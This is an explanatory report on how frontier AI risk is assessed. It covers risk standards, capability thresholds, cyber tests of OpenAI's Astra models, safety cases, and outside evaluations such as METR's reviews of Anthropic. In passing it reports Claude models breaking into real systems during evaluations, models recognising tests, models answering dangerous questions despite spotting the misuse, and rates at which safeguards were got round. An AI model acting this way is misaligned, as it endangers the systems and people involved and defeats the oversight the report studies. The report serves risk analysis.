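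Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. But the scores come from models answering questions, with no novice and no comparison group. They can't show whether a beginner would think to ask the question, could find the same answer in a textbook, or would recognize a wrong answer, which even the best models give to one question in three.

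The benchmark is still useful for things a trial does badly. An evaluator can run it on a new model before release and compare the score with those of older models. Scale keeps the questions private, so a high score is less likely to come from memorised answers. The benchmark also tests safeguards. Models often identified a question's dangerous use and answered anyway, and whether they answered didn't depend on the balance of risk and benefit in the way the researchers had expected. As with the biology test, a low score after serious elicitation would suggest that a model can't help much, while a high score would be a reason to run a trial.

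Evaluators would need trials that test whether people achieve more with higher-scoring models to convert a DualChem score into an estimate of uplift. The Hong trial allowed no such comparison for biology, because its participants switched freely among models from three companies.

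## Turning test results into a risk assessment

To estimate how much harm to expect from a model, the biosecurity official needs more than a biology test score with a margin of error and a trial showing how much the model helps beginners in a laboratory. The expected harm also depends on how many people would try to cause harm, how much damage a successful attempt would do, and how well the safeguards work. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long-established procedures for combining such information. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly use a shorter procedure of their own.

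### Five steps from ISO and NIST

ISO 31000 is the general international standard for managing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies it to AI. Under both, an organisation identifies, analyses, evaluates, treats and monitors its risks. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, divides similar work into four functions. Map covers the context and possible harms, Measure covers analysis and tracking, Manage covers decisions and treatment, and Govern covers who is responsible. Most AI standards of this kind were meant for systems narrower than frontier models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) examines where each step becomes difficult for a frontier model.

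Before the first step, the organisation settles the scope of the assessment, the criteria for an acceptable risk and the definition of risk. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, a definition that would include a developer's loss of customers. The official needs the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety and defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The scope is hard to settle because a frontier model has no single purpose, so the developer has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

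To identify risks, the organisation looks for their sources, the events they could lead to and the consequences, and records them in a register. The register for the biology model might include a beginner getting help with a pathogen and a technician getting hurt after following bad advice about a chemical. Sources of risk include the model's abilities, the tools it can use, who has access to it, and how far people rely on it. Databases of past incidents are an imperfect guide because they depend largely on voluntary reports and over-represent events that attracted publicity.

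The analysis estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, given existing safeguards. The standards recommend using several techniques, since each misses something. Most of the evidence about a frontier model is test scores, and Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to convert a score into a likelihood.

In ISO's sense, risk evaluation means comparing the analysed risk with the criteria, not running a test. The organisation may accept the risk, reduce it or ask for more analysis. It also has to consider its risks together. Suppose a developer accepts up to 500 units of expected harm a year from any one risk, and its model poses eight risks of 450 units each. Each risk is within the limit, but the total is 3,600 units. Most developers' frameworks have no rule for the total.

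Guide 51 ranks safe design as the first choice for treating a risk, protective devices second and instructions to users last, because devices can fail and people can ignore instructions. The rough equivalents for a model are removing dangerous material from its training data, blocking harmful requests, and publishing rules of use. Safe design may be less dependable for AI than for machinery. In October, AISI reported that filtering the training data of openly released protein models was effective, but might not last if someone trained the models further. After treatment, the organisation analyses the remaining risk, called residual risk, and repeats the cycle if it is still too high.

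Analysts use monitoring to compare their predictions with events. An analyst who expected 20 serious attempts at misuse a year and sees 200 has to redo the calculation. Monitoring requires data on which products contain the model, how people use it and what harm follows. Developers share most of this data voluntarily or not at all. Monitoring also has to begin before public release, because developers often use their most capable models internally first.

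### How developers' frameworks differ

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table gives the main differences as of October 2025.

| Step | Risk management standards | The five frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria | State how to measure likelihood, consequences and combinations of risks | Set capability thresholds, mostly in words and with little justification |
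| Identify | Follow a procedure for finding risks, including new ones | Mostly start from a fixed list, such as weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research |
| Analyse | Combine several techniques to estimate likelihood and severity | Rely mainly on model tests, with no clear route from results to risk |
| Evaluate | Compare the risk with the criteria | Compare the capability with the threshold |
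| Treat | Justify the measures, plan them and assess residual risk | Name specific safeguards, but rarely explain how to put them in place |
| Monitor and review | Keep improving the whole system | Plan for updates, and in some cases for reporting serious incidents |

The fixed lists can leave out serious harms. OpenAI's framework covered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Discrimination and slow damage to users' mental health could fail to meet these criteria however much harm they did, so they would need a separate assessment.

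The frameworks also contain useful practices that the standards lack. ISO 31000, for example, is too general to give engineers this kind of guidance. Microsoft checks first for early signs of a dangerous capability and runs the expensive tests only if it finds them. Google gives the model extra software during testing so that the result reflects the systems people are likely to build with it. Meta ties its thresholds to three decisions: stop development, do not release, or release.

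Other industries often state their risk criteria as numbers. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may happen at most once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator sets the aviation limit, whereas AI developers choose their own thresholds.

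### Why a capability threshold does not fix the risk

A simple estimate of yearly harm multiplies three numbers:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 100 people a year attempt some kind of attack, 1% succeed, and each success causes 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 1,000 units a year. If a model doubles everyone's success rate, the expected harm rises to 2,000 units. The table varies the other assumptions but keeps the model's capability the same.

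| Assumption | Expected harm without the model | With the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 attempts | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 attempts | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| The model also raises attempts from 100 to 200 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Safeguards deny help to 90 of 100 attackers | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

If nobody knows whether there will be 10 attempts or 1,000, the increase could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 units. Testing the model can't narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about the attackers. So a capability threshold alone does not determine the level of risk. Two developers with equally capable models could also pose very different risks if one has good safeguards and the other publishes its model for anyone to modify.

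The last column is the marginal risk, the change in risk relative to a baseline. Many developers use marginal risk, but they choose different baselines, such as a world without AI, their own previous model or a competitor's model. A moving baseline can hide a steady rise. If each release is allowed to add 10% to its predecessor's expected harm, ten releases can each pass and together raise expected harm to 2.6 times its starting level. Reporting the total as well as the increase would show the rise.

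A developer could instead derive its capability threshold from a limit on risk. Suppose it accepts at most 500 extra units of harm a year. If there are 100 attempts a year, the model may raise the success rate from 1% to at most 1.5%. The highest acceptable success rate would be 6% with ten attempts and 1.05% with 1,000. No affordable trial could detect a rise from 1% to 1.05%, so with 1,000 attempts the developer would have to rely on safeguards or indirect evidence.

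### The case for thresholds all the same

Capability thresholds have the practical advantage that a developer can check them before release. Anyone with access to the model can test it without knowing how many attackers there will be, which nobody can count in advance.

Test results are much better at showing that a risk is small than at showing how large it is. If a model gives attackers no help, it adds no risk, whether they make ten attempts or 1,000. An assessor with good evidence that a model can't help can therefore skip estimating the number of attempts, which is the hardest part. The argument is weaker for a model that helps a little, because a small improvement multiplied by many attempts can still matter.

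A threshold set in advance also gives a company less room to change its mind when a profitable model is ready, whereas a risk estimate with a hundredfold range would let its managers pick a convenient figure. The threshold has this advantage only if it is clear and somebody would notice the company rewriting it.

Using both a threshold and a risk estimate is probably sensible. The threshold determines when a developer must act, and even a rough risk estimate helps in deciding where to set the threshold and whether the safeguards are enough. The threshold also needs a safety margin for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test. The EU's code of practice calls for this margin, but Ziosi and colleagues (2026) found that developers often omit it.

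### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

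On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. On this preliminary evidence, it restricted the model's network and tool access, paused internal work that did not meet the stricter security rules, and extended automated monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent. "Cannot rule out" seems the right standard for such precautions, because waiting for proof would have meant developing a possibly dangerous model under weaker controls.

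Stronger evidence came almost four months later. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. AISI designed it to test whether a model could find and use an attack path on its own. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI built the network with a security firm over five months and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

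| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. They mainly concern the second route to that level, a complete attack on a well-protected target. Twelve successes in 12 runs make a true success rate below about 74% unlikely on this network, but they don't show how often the model would succeed on others.

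This network was also easier in some respects than a real one because it had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Irregular, an outside tester, reports more mixed results for attacks on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. These results leave some doubt about the first route, although either route is enough for the rating.

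A Critical rating describes a model's capability, but the risk to the public also depends on other factors, such as safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI reports that, with safeguards on, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the rules on cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made eight attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. This is why monitoring that links a user's conversations matters, and OpenAI says it has extended such monitoring for high-risk users.

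To turn the rating into a risk estimate, an assessor would still need to know how many capable attackers would use the model, how many of them the safeguards would stop, and how much damage the rest could do to defended networks. The assessor would also have to subtract any harm that defenders prevent by using the same model to find and fix flaws.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

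The evidence is likely to be better for the judgement about known weapons than for the one about new weapons. For known weapons, specialists can write questions with established answers and run trials on harmless substitutes. For a new weapon there are no established answers, so an assessor has to infer the model's capability from its performance on related tasks, such as solving unfamiliar scientific problems. A mistake in that inference would be hard to spot.

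In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's November judgement but doubted that tests of this kind would detect a sudden jump in capability before it happened. The cyber results support his doubt, at least in that field. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and the next model tested solved it every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

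Some jumps of this kind come from how the test counts success. Suppose a model must complete all 20 steps of an attack. If it has a 70% chance of completing each step, it finishes the attack less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step it finishes 12% of the time, and at 97% it finishes 54% of the time. An evaluator who records only complete attacks therefore sees a sudden jump, even if recording each step would show steady improvement. Irregular's rates also rose more gradually than AISI's results.

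Measuring steps therefore gives earlier warning of a known kind of attack. It helps less with Anthropic's higher threshold, because nobody can list in advance all the steps to a weapon that doesn't exist. Testing more often and setting the threshold well below the dangerous level would make a surprise less likely, but neither can rule one out.

### Asking experts for probabilities

When assessors have no records from which to estimate a number, they often ask experts. In a structured elicitation, the organisers define the quantity exactly, give every expert the same evidence, and ask each one privately for an estimate and a range. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers before the organisers combine them.

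The result can depend on how the experts' answers are combined. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The average is 2.2%, about 22 times the median of 0.1%. The average depends almost entirely on the most worried expert, while the median would stay the same even if that expert said 90%. A report that gives only the combined figure hides the experts' disagreement, which may be the most important finding.

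Nobody can directly check an estimate for a disaster that has never happened, but the organisers can test the experts on related questions that will soon have answers and give more weight to those who do well. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was one such test, and the experts and forecasters overestimated the success rate with AI about fivefold. One trial is not enough to judge the forecasters, but it is a reason to doubt narrow ranges in this field.

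Good performance on ordinary questions is also weak evidence that an expert can estimate very small probabilities. To show that events rated at one in 1,000 don't happen more often than that, an evaluator would need about 3,000 such forecasts without the event happening in any of them. Elicitation is therefore most trustworthy where experts get feedback, such as on how long a laboratory task takes, and least trustworthy for the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

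### Modelling the route to harm

Scenario modelling breaks a disaster into parts that are easier to estimate. Nuclear engineers combine fault trees, which trace a disaster back to its possible causes, with event trees, which trace an initial event forward to its possible outcomes.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a version for AI by Murray and colleagues. The analyst chooses representative scenarios, divides each into a sequence of events, and estimates how often each event would happen without AI. The analyst then uses test scores and other indicators to help estimate how AI changes those frequencies, and combines the estimates in a statistical model. Researchers have used this approach for nine models of cyber risk.

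The 1% success rate in the earlier example could come from four steps with success rates of 50%, 40%, 20% and 25%, since 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.01. If AI raises the third step's rate from 20% to 40%, the overall rate doubles. Raising it to 100% would multiply the overall rate by five, while raising the first step's rate to 100% would only double it. The model shows which abilities are most worth testing and which steps are most worth blocking.

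Multiplying the probabilities of the steps assumes that success at one doesn't make success at the next more likely, but it often does. Suppose half the attackers are skilled and have an 80% chance at each of four steps, while the rest have a 10% chance. Multiplying the average chance of 45% across the four steps gives a success rate of 4%. The actual rate is about 20%, because a skilled attacker has a 41% chance of passing all four. A risk model can also omit a route altogether and so understate the risk, even if its estimates for the other routes are precise.

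Analysts can check a scenario model in pieces even if the whole disaster has never occurred. They can test single steps in trials with harmless substitutes. They can also apply the same method to harms with a long record, such as ransomware attacks on small firms, and see whether it reproduces their frequency. The model should also predict outcomes that monitoring can reveal within months, such as how many users ask for a certain kind of help. If it predicts 50 such users and 5,000 appear, the estimate of the disaster needs revision too. Having two teams model the same risk separately also helps, since a large gap between their answers shows how much depends on the analysts' choices.

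### Building a safety case and checking it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Industries with dangerous equipment commonly use them. AISI has published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities and an example safety case that relies on safeguards against misuse. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to similar arguments in their safety frameworks.

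For the biology model, the main claim might be that its release would add no more than 500 units of expected harm a year. One argument for this is that the model can't give beginners useful help. That argument needs evidence that, for instance, the test covers the difficult parts of the work, the evaluators elicited the model's full ability, and better tools won't soon change the result. If the model turns out to be capable, the developer needs a different argument, based on safeguards. OpenAI's models went from the first situation to the second within a few months. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy could have supported a claim of inability, but the Astra results rule out such a claim.

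Writing the argument down lets a critic challenge a particular claim instead of a general assurance. It also shows how quickly doubts about individual claims add up. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the developer should be only about 77% sure that all five are true. That might be enough for a minor product change, but it is hardly enough when the risk is mass casualties.

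Critics such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argue that safety cases lose value when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and frontier AI fits that description. People who set out to prove a system safe may also look less hard for evidence that it isn't. A safety case can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of, and readers of a long, tidy document may forget this. These are good reasons not to treat a safety case as sufficient for release, but weaker reasons not to write one, because a developer that releases a model without a safety case relies on many of the same assumptions without stating them.

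Operating experience can't validate the main claim when the limit is very strict. To show from experience alone that the yearly chance of disaster is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 years without one. Reviewers can instead test the supporting claims, for example by hiring people to try to defeat the safeguards or by repeating the capability tests with a larger budget. An organiser could also test the review process by planting serious errors in some safety cases, mixing these with sound ones, and counting how many errors the reviewers find. If they miss half, their approval of a real safety case is weak evidence that it is sound.

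## Reporting a risk assessment and having it checked

Reviewers can challenge a safety case only if they can read it. Most people outside a company see only a published system card or risk report. The report on the biology model might contain the 80% score, a rating of "low" and little else. The biosecurity official would not be able to tell whether the safeguards were on during the test, or what score would have led the developer to write "high".

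### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should publish about a benchmark of chemical or biological capability. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Among other things, they complain that developers change known tests without explaining the changes. For example, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions of ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, into open-ended ones for its o3 report. That probably improved the test, but readers can't compare the new score with older ones without knowing exactly what OpenAI changed.

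The criteria fall into six groups. The last column applies them to the biology model's report.

| Group | What the report should state | Biology model's report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat the test relates to, which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, an example question and answer | Nothing |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of items, how the authors made and checked the marking criteria, who or what did the grading | 300 four-option questions |
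| Elicitation | Exact model version, safeguards active during the test, techniques used | Nothing |
| Model performance | Typical or best score, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | 80% |
| Baseline | How people performed and who they were, or another comparison and the reason for it | Nothing |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and its link to the evidence, what would falsify it, predictions for the near future, time allowed for interpretation before release, notable disagreements | "Low" |

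An outsider can grade how well a report meets each of the criteria. At most 23 apply to a single evaluation, since some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. The biology report would satisfy about three. But even a report that met 20 would be nearly useless to the official if it left out the model version, the active safeguards and the results that would rule out danger.

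The criteria on interpretation are the most demanding. A developer that publishes its rule-out score before testing can't quietly change it afterwards. The time allowed for interpretation also matters, because a team with two days between the last result and the release had little chance to investigate anything odd.

STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. Even a complete description of the reported tests also doesn't show whether the developer ran others and left them out.

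Publishing some details, such as an example question about a dangerous procedure, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to give these details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and to include that party's statement in the report. The reader then has to trust the third party. Several people who wrote the standard work at METR and SecureBio, two evaluators that could write such statements.

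STREAM is voluntary. Staff at AI companies advised on it, but that doesn't commit their employers to using it, and it is unclear how far developers have adopted it.

### Four kinds of outside check

People use "independent evaluation" for four activities that can find very different faults.

| Check | What the outsider does | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Compares the "low" rating with the evidence for it | Gaps in the reasoning | False or omitted results |
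| Rerunning the tests | Puts the same 300 questions to the same model with the same settings | Mistakes in running or scoring | A test of the wrong ability |
| Running new tests | Asks the model to explain failed experiments | Abilities the developer didn't test | Weak procedures around the model |
| Auditing the organisation | Reads logs, interviews staff, checks whether the filters really run | Differences between policy and practice | Abilities that nobody has tested |

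A fault at Anthropic shows why the last kind matters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not cover those contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. No test of the model could have revealed this, because the fault was in which conversations the filters covered. Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report.

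Preparing material for an outside reviewer can expose mistakes before the review begins. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts. Staff found these in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

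Many outside tests have covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing is too late and too narrow. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before release, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and the model may recognise the tests. Apollo points out that testing the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind July's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. This example supports the paper's conclusion, though Apollo has an interest in it because it wants to work inside companies as an embedded evaluator.

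Before GPT-5's release in 2025, METR ran its own tests and had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the measurements weren't misleading. However, the answers came from the company being assessed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses a four-week period instead of a single model, and covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

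### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic published its report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February. Misalignment here means that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on a chain of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that unknown, severe misalignment across all settings is very unlikely, that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment, and that the company has considered enough threats. The report lists evaluation awareness among its limitations. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This review can catch errors, but it is weak evidence on whether Claude is trustworthy.

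*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view on 20 October. In the terms of the table above, the reviewers only read the report. They used Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after its comments but kept their conclusions.

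The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

That order of confidence is reasonable. Repeated failure at difficult tasks is fairly direct evidence of what a model can't do, provided it isn't failing on purpose. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good aims, since the model may have recognised the test. But the argument from limited capability weakens with each stronger model, and the other two reasons then have to support the conclusion.

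The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who knew only that some text was missing could not have told that the redactions made the public report more reassuring on this point.

In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summed up the review as METR affirming that the risk is low. "Affirms" is too strong, because METR gave a best guess that rested partly on reasons other than those in the report.

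METR had reached a similar split verdict in May on a different section of Anthropic's February report, about the risk of AI automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was too small. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anyone quoting an outside reviewer's agreement should therefore check whether the reviewer accepted the developer's argument or only its conclusion.

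The reviewers in October had less information than METR's earlier teams. For the first review, METR (2025) obtained additional non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. For a review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. Its main disagreement with Anthropic in that review was that evaluation awareness might weaken the company's alignment results.

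Anthropic largely agreed with the reviews of its 2025 report. It does not seem to have published a reply to the October 2026 review by early December. Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced better access for METR. Better access addresses the limited information behind the review, but not the criticism of the evidence.

### Better access, more redaction

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a METR team access much like an employee's. In the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 春夏冬 (2026) says that six people received company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

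A first result appeared on 5 November, from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. Its staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

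Readers can check only part of the evidence on AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

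Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that outsiders' access to AI companies produces useful results. The November assessment illustrates the title's point, because METR got evidence from its access but the public mostly got a judgement to take on trust. An official who doubted the figure of two could not recalculate it from the published material.

The access still led to corrections that no outsider could have made. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more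 informative. The public wording was accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, argues that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or falsify. She also argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor can check whether a filter ran on every conversation in March, but can't check a risk rating of "low" in the same way until the developer defines the term.

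One partial remedy would be to show the redacted evidence to a second evaluator or a government institute and publish whether it agrees with METR. This would do the developer little commercial harm if the second body kept the evidence confidential. It would also test whether the conclusion depends on who assesses the evidence, which a single team's report can't show.

### Who chooses, pays and opens the door

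A developer normally picks its evaluator, pays for the work and decides what the evaluator may see. Each of these gives the developer some influence over the findings, even if nobody asks for a favourable result. An evaluator that wants another contract may soften its wording, and a developer with several candidates may pick the one that has been least critical in the past.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it received free tokens for using the models and used most of them to analyse data. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. An organisation that exists to study frontier companies still depends on them for access.

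Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

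METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties haven't made it docile. Evaluators who were protecting Anthropic probably wouldn't have called its report far from adequate or pointed out the miscounted survey answer. But published criticisms can't show how often reviewers left out a doubt. They also don't answer Gyges's point about authority, because METR can tell the public that a risk is high but can't make Anthropic do anything about it.

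### Accreditation of testers and auditors

Accreditation is formal confirmation by an authorised body that a tester is competent to do particular work. The accreditation body examines the tester, who in turn examines the product. The international standards divide the work as follows.

| Standard | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies, which judge a product, process or installation against requirements |
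| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | The accreditation bodies themselves |

Under ISO/IEC 17025, assessors examine whether a laboratory's staff are competent, whether it has validated its methods, how it calculates uncertainty and how it protects its impartiality. Laboratories also compare results with each other, often by measuring the same sample. AI testers could do this by using the same fixed copy of a model and set of questions. If four testers reported scores between 78% and 81% and a fifth reported 62%, the fifth would need to find out why before anyone relied on its other work.

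A laboratory's accreditation covers only the tests it names, which limits its current use for AI. An accreditation body could probably assess whether a laboratory runs an automated benchmark correctly. It would struggle to accredit anyone to judge the risk of misalignment, because there is no validated method to assess them against. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is specific to AI but covers auditors of company processes, who may be good at checking records but not know enough virology to check an assessment of biological risk.

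Nor does accreditation guarantee independence. A company's in-house laboratory can qualify under ISO/IEC 17025 if it manages the threats to its impartiality.

### A clearinghouse for auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal clearinghouse so that AI developers don't choose or directly pay their own auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign an auditor to each job. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the auditors. The proposal goes further than one of its models, US financial auditing, in which a board oversees the auditors but each company still hires its own.

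An experiment in another field gives this design some support. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and other economists had pollution auditors assigned to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors falsely reported factories as compliant much less often than auditors the factories had chosen and paid. Part of the improvement may have come from the rechecks, which would be the hardest part to copy because a second inspector could recheck a chimney with the same instrument, but no such instrument exists for AI risk.

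Under the proposal, the developer controls access unless a law or the terms of membership require otherwise. Membership is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide could also stay out. The memo recommends private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more political influence. A federal clearinghouse, which would decide who audits whom, could come under the same influence.

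Neutral assignment could also leak confidential information between developers. An auditor who worked at OpenAI in spring and Anthropic in autumn would carry valuable knowledge from one to the other, however honest they were. Anthropic's redactions suggest that developers take this risk seriously. Long contracts with one company would reduce the leakage, but they would also give the auditor time to form friendships there that could compromise their independence.

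With more testers, models would also run without their safeguards in more places. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations built by one outside partner, where a setup mistake connected Claude to the open internet. Accreditation could help, because an assessor can check whether a laboratory is isolated from the internet without settling any dispute about how to measure risk.

Qualified assessors are also scarce. METR's November assessment took about 28 person-weeks and covered a single kind of risk. Doing the same twice a year at nine companies would take about 500 person-weeks, or roughly 11 people working full-time. Covering four kinds of risk would take 44 people. That number is modest, but these people would have to understand frontier models well enough to notice a misleading result, and developers pay very well for that skill. If only two accredited firms could assess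 biological risk, assigning them neutrally would change little.

Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also ease the shortage of specialists, because a less experienced team can rerun a well-documented test while the specialists look for what the test missed. The clearinghouse would be most useful for repeatable tests, because a second auditor can rerun them and find out if the first was too lenient.

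### The AI Safety Index

An outsider can also grade companies without their permission. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, does this twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It collects evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then grade each company in six areas, and the institute averages their grades. The summer 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June.

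| Company | Overall score (A = 4.0) | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | Yes |
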